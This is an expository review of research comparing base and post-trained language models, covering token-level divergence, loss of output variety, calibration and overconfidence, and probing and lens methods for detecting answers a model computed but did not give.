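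These refusal openings are highly uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and the tuned Gemma model began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Once such an opening is in place, the base models already support the rest of the refusal. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without a supplied opening, but to 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

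The low divergence at later positions applies to one unusual context, in which a harmful answer is already under way. In that context, the tuned model predicts the next tokens much as the base model does. The result doesn't measure how the two models differ in the later sentences of a refusal, because the tested text contains no refusals.

### Supervised fine-tuning changes more positions than reinforcement learning

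In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) applied Lin's method to models trained on synthetic reasoning problems. They compared SFT with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. SFT shifted about as many tokens as chat tuning had, while GRPO shifted almost none.

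| Comparison | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Before and after SFT on reasoning (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Before and after GRPO on reasoning (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The words that shifted after SFT included many from the phrasing of the training problems, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid". Those that shifted after GRPO were more often words used in calculation, such as "count", "sum" and "operation".

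GRPO still improved performance more than SFT, raising Qwen3-8B's average on general reasoning benchmarks from 60.2 to 63.8, compared with 61.7 for SFT. The number of shifted tokens is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's performance has changed. The starting models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, had all already been through post-training, so the shares of shifted tokens describe what a further round of training changed and may understate the distance from a true base model.

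Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team avoided this problem in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) by starting from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Unlike the KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. If a base model gives "Yes" and "No" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and its tuned version gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.28.

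On answers to competition mathematics problems, more than 98% of token positions had near-zero divergence from the base model after reinforcement learning with SimpleRL. The figure was over 83% with DAPO, which permits larger updates and has no KL penalty, so the sparsity doesn't depend on explicitly penalizing divergence from the base model. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions and raised divergence throughout the answer. Reinforcement learning concentrated its changes at the beginning, with a smaller rise near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops.

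Where reinforcement learning changed the distribution, it mostly moved probability among tokens that were already candidates under the base model. But DAPO also overrode some of the base model's confident predictions. Those are the clearest cases of diversion in these data, because the displaced tokens had strong support in the base model.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a less superficial pattern in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*. They took answers from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and checked how often smaller models from the same family would have chosen a different token. The disagreement rate for a 1.5-billion-parameter base model fell to about 20% early in the answer, then rose again and stayed around 30%. With ordinary instruction tuning, the rate did not rise again. Disagreement was concentrated at the start of sentences, on words such as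 "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", and dropped from about 40% to 15% within a few tokens.

Comparing a 32B model with a 1.5B one mixes the effects of size and training, but size alone can't explain the rebound, because a 1.5B reasoning model disagreed with the 32B one much less. The contrast with *Sparse but Critical* may come from the training method. Distillation teaches a model to imitate another model's reasoning, and imitation also changed positions throughout the answer in the Qwen Pilot Team's tests. Calling words like "wait" stylistic understates their role, since "wait" can start a check that changes the final answer.

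### Agreement at most positions can hide a different answer

The token-shift method gives the base model the tuned model's preceding words at every step, so it tests whether the base model can continue an answer, but not whether it would have produced one on its own. In the invented example above, the base model agrees on "question" only because "Great" comes before it. One shifted token can therefore create a run of unshifted ones, all of which count as agreement.

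Even models that agree at most positions are unlikely to write the same text. If the base model matches the tuned one at 77.7% of positions and each match is independent, it has about an 8% chance of reproducing the first ten tokens of the tuned model's output by greedy decoding. Real matches aren't independent, and early positions match less often than average, so the true chance is probably lower. At GRPO's 95.1%, the same calculation gives less than a 1% chance of reproducing 100 tokens. Many of the differing texts might still mean the same thing, so the effect on the answer needs a separate test.

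In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) let a base model write an answer and inserted a word from a small tuned model whenever the probability of the base model's top token fell below a threshold. In one problem, 39 girls and 4 boys tried out for a basketball team, 26 of them were called back, and the model had to work out how many were not. Llama-2-70B, a base model, answered 21 on its own. With a few inserted words, including "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's", it worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 17.

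Across 11 benchmarks, this method raised Llama-2-70B's average score from 33.8 to 57.9, slightly above its chat version's 56.7, while affecting only around 10% of the output tokens. The small model that supplied the words scored 42.5 alone, so it can't have contributed all the answers. Part of the gain may come from getting the base model to attempt the task at all. Chan and colleagues argue that a base model's output can't count as a genuine attempt at a correct answer, and Lin and colleagues found that base models often repeat the question or invent new ones.

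The Qwen Pilot Team swapped tokens between a base model and its reinforcement-learned version. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers progressively recovered the gains from training. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers reduced performance to the base level. Since the model receiving the tokens wrote the rest of each answer, these results are causal evidence that a small set of token choices accounts for much of the difference in accuracy. They don't show where in the network the difference arises, because a changed token may reflect changes to computation in many layers.

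Some of the tokens that change affect more than style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* includes a problem about the total cost of pastries priced at $204, $160 and $330. Llama-2's chat model gave the correct total of $694. Given the same preceding steps, the base model gave a higher probability to 8 than to 6 as the first digit of the total. Most of the other shifted tokens in that answer affected only wording or layout, such as "To" in place of a heading mark. Counting tokens by type would therefore make the change look almost entirely stylistic, even though the changed digit determined whether the answer was right.

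The same experimenters also adapted only the base model's final projection. This brought the divergence close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, but not at later positions. It recovered on average 58% of the improvement in grade-school mathematics and 78% in truthfulness. The early differences between the models were larger but easier to reproduce by changing the last step, while some of the smaller, later differences seem to depend on computation before that step.

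The base model's confidence in its top token helps show whether a shift diverted the output or settled an open choice. With Llama-2-70B on mathematics problems, Fei and colleagues found that the base model's top token had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the shifted positions. Most shifts therefore occurred where the base model gave no token a majority of the probability, and only a minority displaced a token that it strongly favoured.

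The method also does not cover contexts that only the base model would have reached, because the tuned model writes the text. If the base model would have mentioned a fact that the tuned model leaves out, the omission does not appear at any position in the comparison.

### Recovering tuned answers by prompting the base model

If post-training mostly selects among behaviours that the base model already has, a suitable prompt should get similar answers from the base model. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt with general instructions and three worked examples in the style of an assistant. On their benchmark, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or surpassed the tuned versions when given this prompt.

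URIAL did not bring weaker base models up to the level of their tuned versions. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* reports tests on Llama-2-7B in which the prompt recovered most of the safety behaviour but very little of the arithmetic. It cut the share of harmful answers from 66% to 7%, but raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics only from 3.7% to 4.9%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model.

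In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) set the stricter target of reproducing what a particular tuned model would have written. They measured the overlap between two answers as the number of word stems in both divided by the number in either. Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to the same open-ended question overlapped by 0.34 on average. They then drew five answers from the base model for each question and took the one closest to the chat model's answer. With their best prompts, its average overlap with the chat model's answer was 0.33. On a second set of questions, about disputed topics, the figures were 0.36 for the chat model and 0.31 for the base model.

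Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment captures a useful subset of the base model's behaviour without extending it. Their results support this for the form and general content of such answers, but the best prompts helped the base model a lot by including example answers from the chat model and a summary of its answer to the question under test. The comparison also favours the base model because it sets the best of five base-model attempts against the average similarity between chat answers. The experiments covered only models of up to 7 billion parameters on two sets of English questions, and left out tasks such as mathematics, where tuned models have a clearer advantage.

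One measure of what post-training adds is how much help a base model needs without it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that pretraining makes strong performance reachable on mathematics, translation and instruction following, but that reaching the highest scores could take adaptation programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same performance. A base model can therefore have a capability that is much harder to use before post-training than after it.

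Recovery by prompting shows that a base model can produce text like a tuned model's, which limits how much post-training must have added. It doesn't show whether the tuned model can still produce what the base model would have written, which is the question that bears on whether a displaced token's information survives.

### The chat template changes the comparison

All these comparisons require giving both models the same input, but the base model may not have learned the special tokens of a chat template. A token's low rank in the base model might then be due to the format. Plain text avoids this problem but removes the format in which the tuned model learned to act as an assistant.

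The prompt format can affect a model's output more than the tuning does. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures how far models stray from a given distribution when they draw answers from it, with 0 as a perfect match. Qwen2.5-Instruct scored 0.540 in its chat template but 0.317 in the question-and-answer format written for the base model. The base model scored 0.198 in that format. The gap between the two models was about 0.34 when each used its own format and 0.12 when they shared one. The scores come from separate runs, so the comparison is approximate. The larger gap is still an effect of post-training, which taught the model to respond to the template, but the full effect appears only when the template is present.

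The template also affects the content of answers. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time. With chat templates, most called time a river or a weaver. Without them, the models also offered a mirror, an architect and a currency. *LLM DNA* (2025) recommends leaving the template out when comparing base and chat models, because this made its method 1 to 3% more accurate at detecting which models are related. But when measuring diversion, removing the template may hide some of the change that post-training made.

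*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) uses a more closely matched comparison. Qwen3-8B-Base comes with the same chat template as Qwen3-8B, so both models received the same tokens. The experimenters started each model's tool call with the same fixed text and measured the difference between the logits for two competing tools in a single pass. Neither model generated any text, so differences in earlier output couldn't affect the result. In this pair and two others, post-training increased the preference for the tool associated with a genuine template marker. None of the base models favoured that tool, and two of the three disfavoured it.

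A sound comparison requires the tuned model's own base checkpoint and runs of both models with and without the chat template. Comparing the two models in the same format shows the effect of post-training in that format, and comparing the two formats in the same model shows the effect of the template. Recording probabilities as well as ranks would distinguish strongly supported tokens from near ties. Repeating the test on text written by the base model would cover contexts that the tuned model avoids.

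## Loss of variety and of calibrated confidence in answers

Post-training changes how widely a model spreads its probability, as well as which token is most likely. If users ask a tuned model the same harmless question many times, its answers usually resemble one another more than the base model's would. The probability it gives an answer also tends to be a worse guide to whether the answer is correct. In both cases, probability moves away from alternatives the base model supports, even though the model doesn't refuse to answer.

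### The stage at which variety falls

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One is the base model. The Think line is trained to write out its reasoning before answering, while the Instruct line is trained to answer directly, and both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone. Each model generated 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing.

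The experimenters removed any reasoning text and measured the variety of the final answers in four ways. A lexical measure counts distinct word sequences, adjusted for length. A semantic measure turns each answer into a vector representing its meaning and averages the distance between pairs, so 0 means all the answers have the same meaning. The Vendi score converts the same comparisons into an effective number of different answers, from 1 to 16. A logical measure uses a classifier to detect whether answers imply or contradict one another.

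The table shows the change in semantic variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct use the same sequence of methods, so the method alone can't explain where the loss occurs. Karouzos and colleagues point to the data. Think's SFT examples came from only two teacher models, and a model that imitates two similar teachers gains little variety beyond theirs. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already lost its variety, and its broader data restored a median of 40% of what was lost. The two lines differ in starting point as well as data, and no experiment varied the data alone.

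Separate experiments support the idea that SFT raises or lowers variety to bring it closer to that of its examples. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same (Σᵢ pᵢ²). With four equally likely answers, this probability is 0.25. If a model instead gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, it is 0.52, about twice as high. They trained four instruction-tuned models on people's responses to three social surveys. Three of the models started at 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level, and with enough examples all four came close to it. On programming problems, where they compared the structure of solutions, the models started at 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level, and SFT moved them towards it whether they started above or below it.

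Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence of the target from the model. A divergence of 0.04 limits the gap to 0.2. The bound no longer restricts the gap once the divergence reaches 1, which can easily happen with long answers.

Preference data can narrow output too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes part of the loss to annotators' systematic preference for familiar text. Suppose this preference adds α ln π_ref(y) to the reward, which favors text that is more likely under the reference model. For answers with otherwise equal rewards, the KL-regularized optimum is then proportional to π_ref(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, even though no annotator judged the third answer to be wrong.

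Most of the lost variety is in meaning. On story prompts, the Think model used more varied words than the base model but told more similar stories. The lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Whether the loss is in the weights or the format

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether writing out reasoning itself leads every attempt to the same answer. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning block, which forced them to answer directly. They report that variety did not recover on any task and conclude that the loss is in the weights.

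Their detailed results support this for most tasks, but not for summarization. Suppressing the reasoning doubled the semantic variety of Reddit post summaries from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On one set of news articles, it raised variety from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model, but it also made the summaries much worse, so some of the added variety may come from bad summaries. On prompts about contested values, variety barely rose, from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model. The format still appears to matter for summarization, while the weights account for nearly all the loss on contested questions.

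### Whether the lost answers are still available

Post-training produces a separate checkpoint, so anyone who has the base model can still sample its full range of answers. Many of those answers are wrong. On grade-school mathematics, the base Olmo model solved 56% of problems in a single attempt and the Think model solved 93%. But with 16 attempts per problem, every model got at least one correct answer on 94 to 97% of problems. Taking the most common of the 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4. On this task, post-training mostly made the model give the base model's most common answer in a single attempt.

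Tuning can reduce variety by removing wrong answers or by removing good alternatives, so Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. In this measurement, 83% of the drop in variety remained on an instruction-following test, 57 to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming benchmark and under 10% on another. Stories can't be filtered for correctness, but judges compared their quality. They preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, although the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

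A tuned model may also still be able to give answers that it rarely gives when asked for just one. Verbalized sampling asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, and then draws from that list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers worked about as well. On simple questions with many valid answers, two tuned models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o, each listed more than 92% of the valid answers in lists of up to 100. The test included no base model, though, and listing is easier than sampling independently because each new item can depend on the ones already written.

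### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that calibration is separate from accuracy. For example, a model that always answers with confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

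ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Four hypothetical models give the same 100 answers and differ only in their confidence. Of these answers, 69 are correct, with 45 correct in a group of 60 and 24 correct in the remaining group of 40.

| Model | Confidence on the 60 (75% correct) | Confidence on the 40 (60% correct) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
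| B | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Model A's ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model B is badly overconfident, but it separates the groups as well as A does, so replacing 0.99 with 0.75 and 0.85 with 0.60 would calibrate it perfectly. Model C's confidence would not distinguish the groups even after such a correction. Model D has an ECE of 0 but is no better than C at indicating which answers to trust.

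### Tuned models are often too confident

In 2023, OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pretrained model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but post-training made the match much worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public documents for nine later models and model families, including GPT-5.5, and found no calibration results for any of them.

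In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, measuring confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models without a chat template and 0.22 with it. Post-training therefore caused most of the increase, even though it also raised accuracy. The effect varied widely between models. With the template, the ECE was 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

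The same experimenters then showed tuned models a question with an answer already supplied and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 0.16 to 0.27 higher, depending on how they asked, when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's turn, and calibration was worse. Moving the answer to the user's turn is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence. The improvement need not reflect any extra knowledge, because lowering every confidence by the same amount would also improve an overconfident model's expected calibration error.

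Asking a model to state its confidence in words gives mixed results. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that, with a temperature adjustment, stated confidence often more than halved the ECE of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2. But when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their tuned models for percentages, the ECE was between 0.41 and 0.71. They asked about each of the four options separately, so the percentages, unlike the letter probabilities, did not have to add up to 100.

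Not every recent model is overconfident. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short texts to their writers' ages and genders. Three models were at or near chance, with average confidence of 73 to 88%, while Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with average confidence of 67%. Three texts are too few to estimate calibration in general, and the test included no base models.

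### Long answers and mathematics

When the whole answer is a letter, as in a multiple-choice question, the letter's probability is a natural measure of confidence. The same answer to an open question can be worded as "Paris" or "It's Paris", so no single token's probability measures confidence in it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7.

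In more than 650 evaluations, base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including on mathematics. When they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On easy problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts reached a wrong answer, so the share of attempts that gave the most common answer was lower than its accuracy. Tuned models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones.

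*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* by Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) reports poor calibration even before further training. On problems from two years of a mathematics competition, every model they tested had an ECE above 0.3, mostly from overconfidence. They call these base models, but one of them, Qwen3-8B, had already been post-trained. Their results show that models can be severely overconfident before a new round of reinforcement learning, but not that pretraining alone causes this.

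### Likelihood training and reward training

Likelihood training and reward training might affect confidence differently. Suppose that, on some type of question, one answer is right 60% of the time and the only alternative 40%. If a model gives the first answer with probability q, its expected log loss is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6, so likelihood training favours matching the frequencies. A reward of 1 for a correct answer has an expected value of 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1, so reward training favours always giving the first answer, which raises accuracy from 52% to 60%.

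Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument about likelihood to long answers. If a model puts 70% of its probability on answers with one meaning but is right only 60% of the time, shifting some of that probability elsewhere would lower its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvement is left. They assume that pretraining finds these improvements, and expect this to hold when the network can predict the meaning of its answer before writing it, which long reasoning prevents. In one family of models based on Mistral-7B, the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, as the theory suggests.

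In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with three methods and averaged the results over seven benchmarks.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT improved calibration far more than the other methods, but GRPO and DPO also lowered the ECE slightly. Xie and colleagues attribute these small reductions to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without making confidence more informative. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment measures how well each method restores calibration in a sharpened model, not how much calibration the earlier training removed. *Balancing Classification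 and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found a similar contrast. Its GRPO models were 3% more accurate than its SFT models, but most of the GRPO models' confidences stayed near 1. Only the GRPO models reasoned before deciding, which may explain part of this difference.

Ma and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B during GRPO training on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They measured calibration error only in the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, so that better accuracy would not hide overconfidence, and this error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

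They also state, too strongly, that without a term that rewards spread, every optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct solution. A model gets the full reward whenever all its probability is on correct solutions, however it divides that probability among them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to probabilities proportional to reward instead of concentrating them on one outcome.

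Reward training doesn't always damage calibration, and when the task is to predict a probability, the details of the algorithm can matter more than whether it uses rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probabilities of random outcomes. Standard GRPO pushed the predictions to the extremes, with an expected calibration error of 0.24. The error stayed below 0.01 for two other reinforcement learning methods and for GRPO without the step that divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group.

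### When a sharper distribution discards information

A user who wants one answer is better served by a model that always gives the most likely one. But such a model may assign a probability near 1 both to an answer that is right 60% of the time and to one that is right 99% of the time. Its output then no longer shows the difference, which may or may not remain inside the network.

Some sharpening can be reversed. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model trained with human feedback looked very miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. Dividing by a constant keeps the options in the same order and adds no information about the question, so the tuned model's logits must still have carried the uncertainty. The paper warns that more intensive training might cause distortions that this rescaling can't repair.

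Xie and colleagues show the practical drawback by letting a model look up documents only when its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. The starting model's confidence still separated many right answers from wrong ones, but raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased its lookups only from 25.0% to 30.6% of questions, because few of its confidences lay between those values. After SFT, the same change increased lookups from 1.6% to 83.5%. SFT may have recovered gradations of confidence that the network still represented, or it may have taught new ones, since its training data covered the same benchmarks.

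Sharpening does the most harm when the model's favoured answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, every Olmo model in the comparison was less accurate when it used the majority of 16 answers than when it gave a single answer. Training that concentrates probability on the majority answer would make the model repeat such mistakes more consistently, so users who sampled several answers would see little sign of the error.

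## Ways to detect an answer the model computed but did not give

When a model refuses or answers wrongly, its output can't show whether it computed a better answer, so researchers look for one in its internal states. Probes and lenses can show internal support for an answer, but only interventions can show that this support is causal.

### Probes

A linear probe multiplies a model's internal state h at one layer and position by a trained matrix W to give a score for each possible label, z = Wh. To test whether a model represents how often a letter occurs in a word, researchers collect its states for thousands of words, label them with the correct counts and train W to predict the labels. High accuracy on new words means that the state contains the count, or other information from which a linear classifier can predict it.

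A probe can also score well by memorizing word identities, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, so researchers introduced control tasks, in which each word gets a random label. If a probe reaches 85% on the real labels and 80% on random ones, the first figure is poor evidence that the model represents the concept. Testing the probe only on words absent from its training data also guards against memorization. Neither check rules out that the model's state contains only the spelling and the probe does the counting.

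### Lenses

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer:

logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(hₗ))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalization. The result is a probability for every token, as if the network had stopped at layer l. The logit lens needs no training, so it can't learn answers from labels, but it assumes that layer l already stores each token along its output direction. In GPT-2's early layers, the top token was sometimes a simple guess and sometimes nonsense such as "Garland". The lens can also miss information that the model has. In one text, the next word should have been "plasma", which had already appeared earlier, but it ranked low until the last few layers.

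*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens over others until the very end of the network. It fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). The tuned lens addresses this with a trained correction for each layer:

tuned lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

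Researchers choose the tuned lens's matrix Aₗ and vector bₗ so that its output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes the lens better at predicting the model's output but poor at finding a displaced answer, because if the model has learned to refuse, the lens learns to predict the refusal.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a prompt that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onwards, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. In the first third of the network, almost all the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its bias term bₗ, which is the same for every input.

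The Jacobian lens, introduced in the same paper, starts from a causal question: how would a small change in this state affect what the model outputs, now or later? The Jacobian is the matrix of those effects, and the lens uses its average:

Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t]

Jacobian lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

The average runs over positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and by default 1,000 prompts. If Jₗ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens.

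The lens averages over contexts, so it measures what a state generally disposes the model to output. Suppose that strengthening some component of the state by 0.01 raises the logit for "Paris" by 0.02 in one context and by nothing in another. The average effect across the two is a logit increase of 1 per unit, so the lens associates the component with "Paris" in both contexts, even though it has no effect in the second. The lens also extrapolates from small changes to whole states. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the bias of that approximation.

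The Jacobian lens's developers compared it with the other two lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the output, and the Jacobian lens recovered this concept most reliably in all six sets. On multi-step questions, deleting its directions from the model's states changed the output about twice as much as deleting those of the other lenses. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but its developers don't consider this a defect because the lens is meant to find intermediate steps.

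Outside tests of the Jacobian lens had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, but the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. The reviewer expects the lens to be more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. An informal test on GPT-2 small and medium found that the lens ranked the model's own next token worse than the logit lens did at 33 of 34 layers. Its developers also found it weakest at next-token prediction, but in the GPT-2 test it did worse than the logit lens even on tokens up to five positions ahead, which it should capture. Both GPT-2 models had fewer than 400 million parameters, so the method may need larger models.

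The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" can appear only as two separate entries, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. Results also depend on the rank threshold researchers choose. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for suppressed answers in Minerva-7B and required the correct token to rank in the top 10. The Jacobian lens found 25 cases and the logit lens found 21. In the four cases that only the Jacobian lens found, it ranked the correct token 8th or 9th, while the logit lens ranked it 17th to 21st.

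### Decodable information and discarded drafts

A model can represent information that plays no part in its answer. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that detects whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct is processing a true statement. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal state into many separate features, then deleted features in groups of equal size. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The probe's weights alone did not identify which features the model used.

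The gap between how accurate probes are and how well their directions control predictions varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether probes could recover a word's category and whether the directions they found could control the model's predictions. Two Llama models scored fairly well on both tests, while Qwen3 14B often had reasonable probe accuracy but weak control.

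Lens results need similar caution, because a token favoured in a middle layer may be an early guess that later layers replace. After the words "model with 175", one middle-layer guess in GPT-2 was "million". The final prediction was a comma, and the actual next word was "billion". *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) calls this kind of process "guess-then-refine".

The correct token can peak in the middle layers by chance. If the possible answers are 1, 2 and 3 and the middle layers rank one of them highest at random, it will be the correct one a third of the time. Collecting only those cases would produce many apparent examples of suppressed answers. A fair test also counts how often wrong answers peak and then disappear.

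### Changing the model's states

The simplest intervention is steering, which replaces the state h with h + αv, where v is a direction associated with some concept and α sets the strength. The direction might come from a lens or from the average difference between states on two kinds of prompt. Adding the direction for "Paris" can make a model output "Paris" even if it had not computed that answer, so the test is more informative if the added vector doesn't contain the answer.

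One alternative is to remove whatever competes with the answer. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* reports 11 corrections after deleting the false answer's direction, and none after deleting a random direction, an unrelated token's direction or the true answer's direction. According to the paper, its automatic scoring is unreliable and can count an answer as corrected when it was already right or had become worse. Deleting the false answer's direction also degraded 3 of the 25 responses.

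Activation patching replaces a state in one run of a model with the corresponding state from another run. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, used it to study how models count letters. They ran a "clean" prompt, such as "The number of a's in apple is", and a "corrupted" one that replaced "apple" with "ada". In each run they measured Δ, the logit of the clean prompt's correct answer minus the average logit of the two strongest wrong answers. They then copied one clean state into the corrupted run and calculated how much of the difference it restored:

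restoration = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

If Δ is 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after patching, the copied state restores half the difference. A negative score means the clean state shifts the output away from the correct answer.

Patching can overturn an explanation that looked plausible from other measurements. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested the suspicion that feed-forward networks in layers 28 to 35 were suppressing the correct answer. Patching each network's output separately did not produce a large enough effect to explain the suppression, which seemed to be the sum of many small contributions from attention and feed-forward networks.

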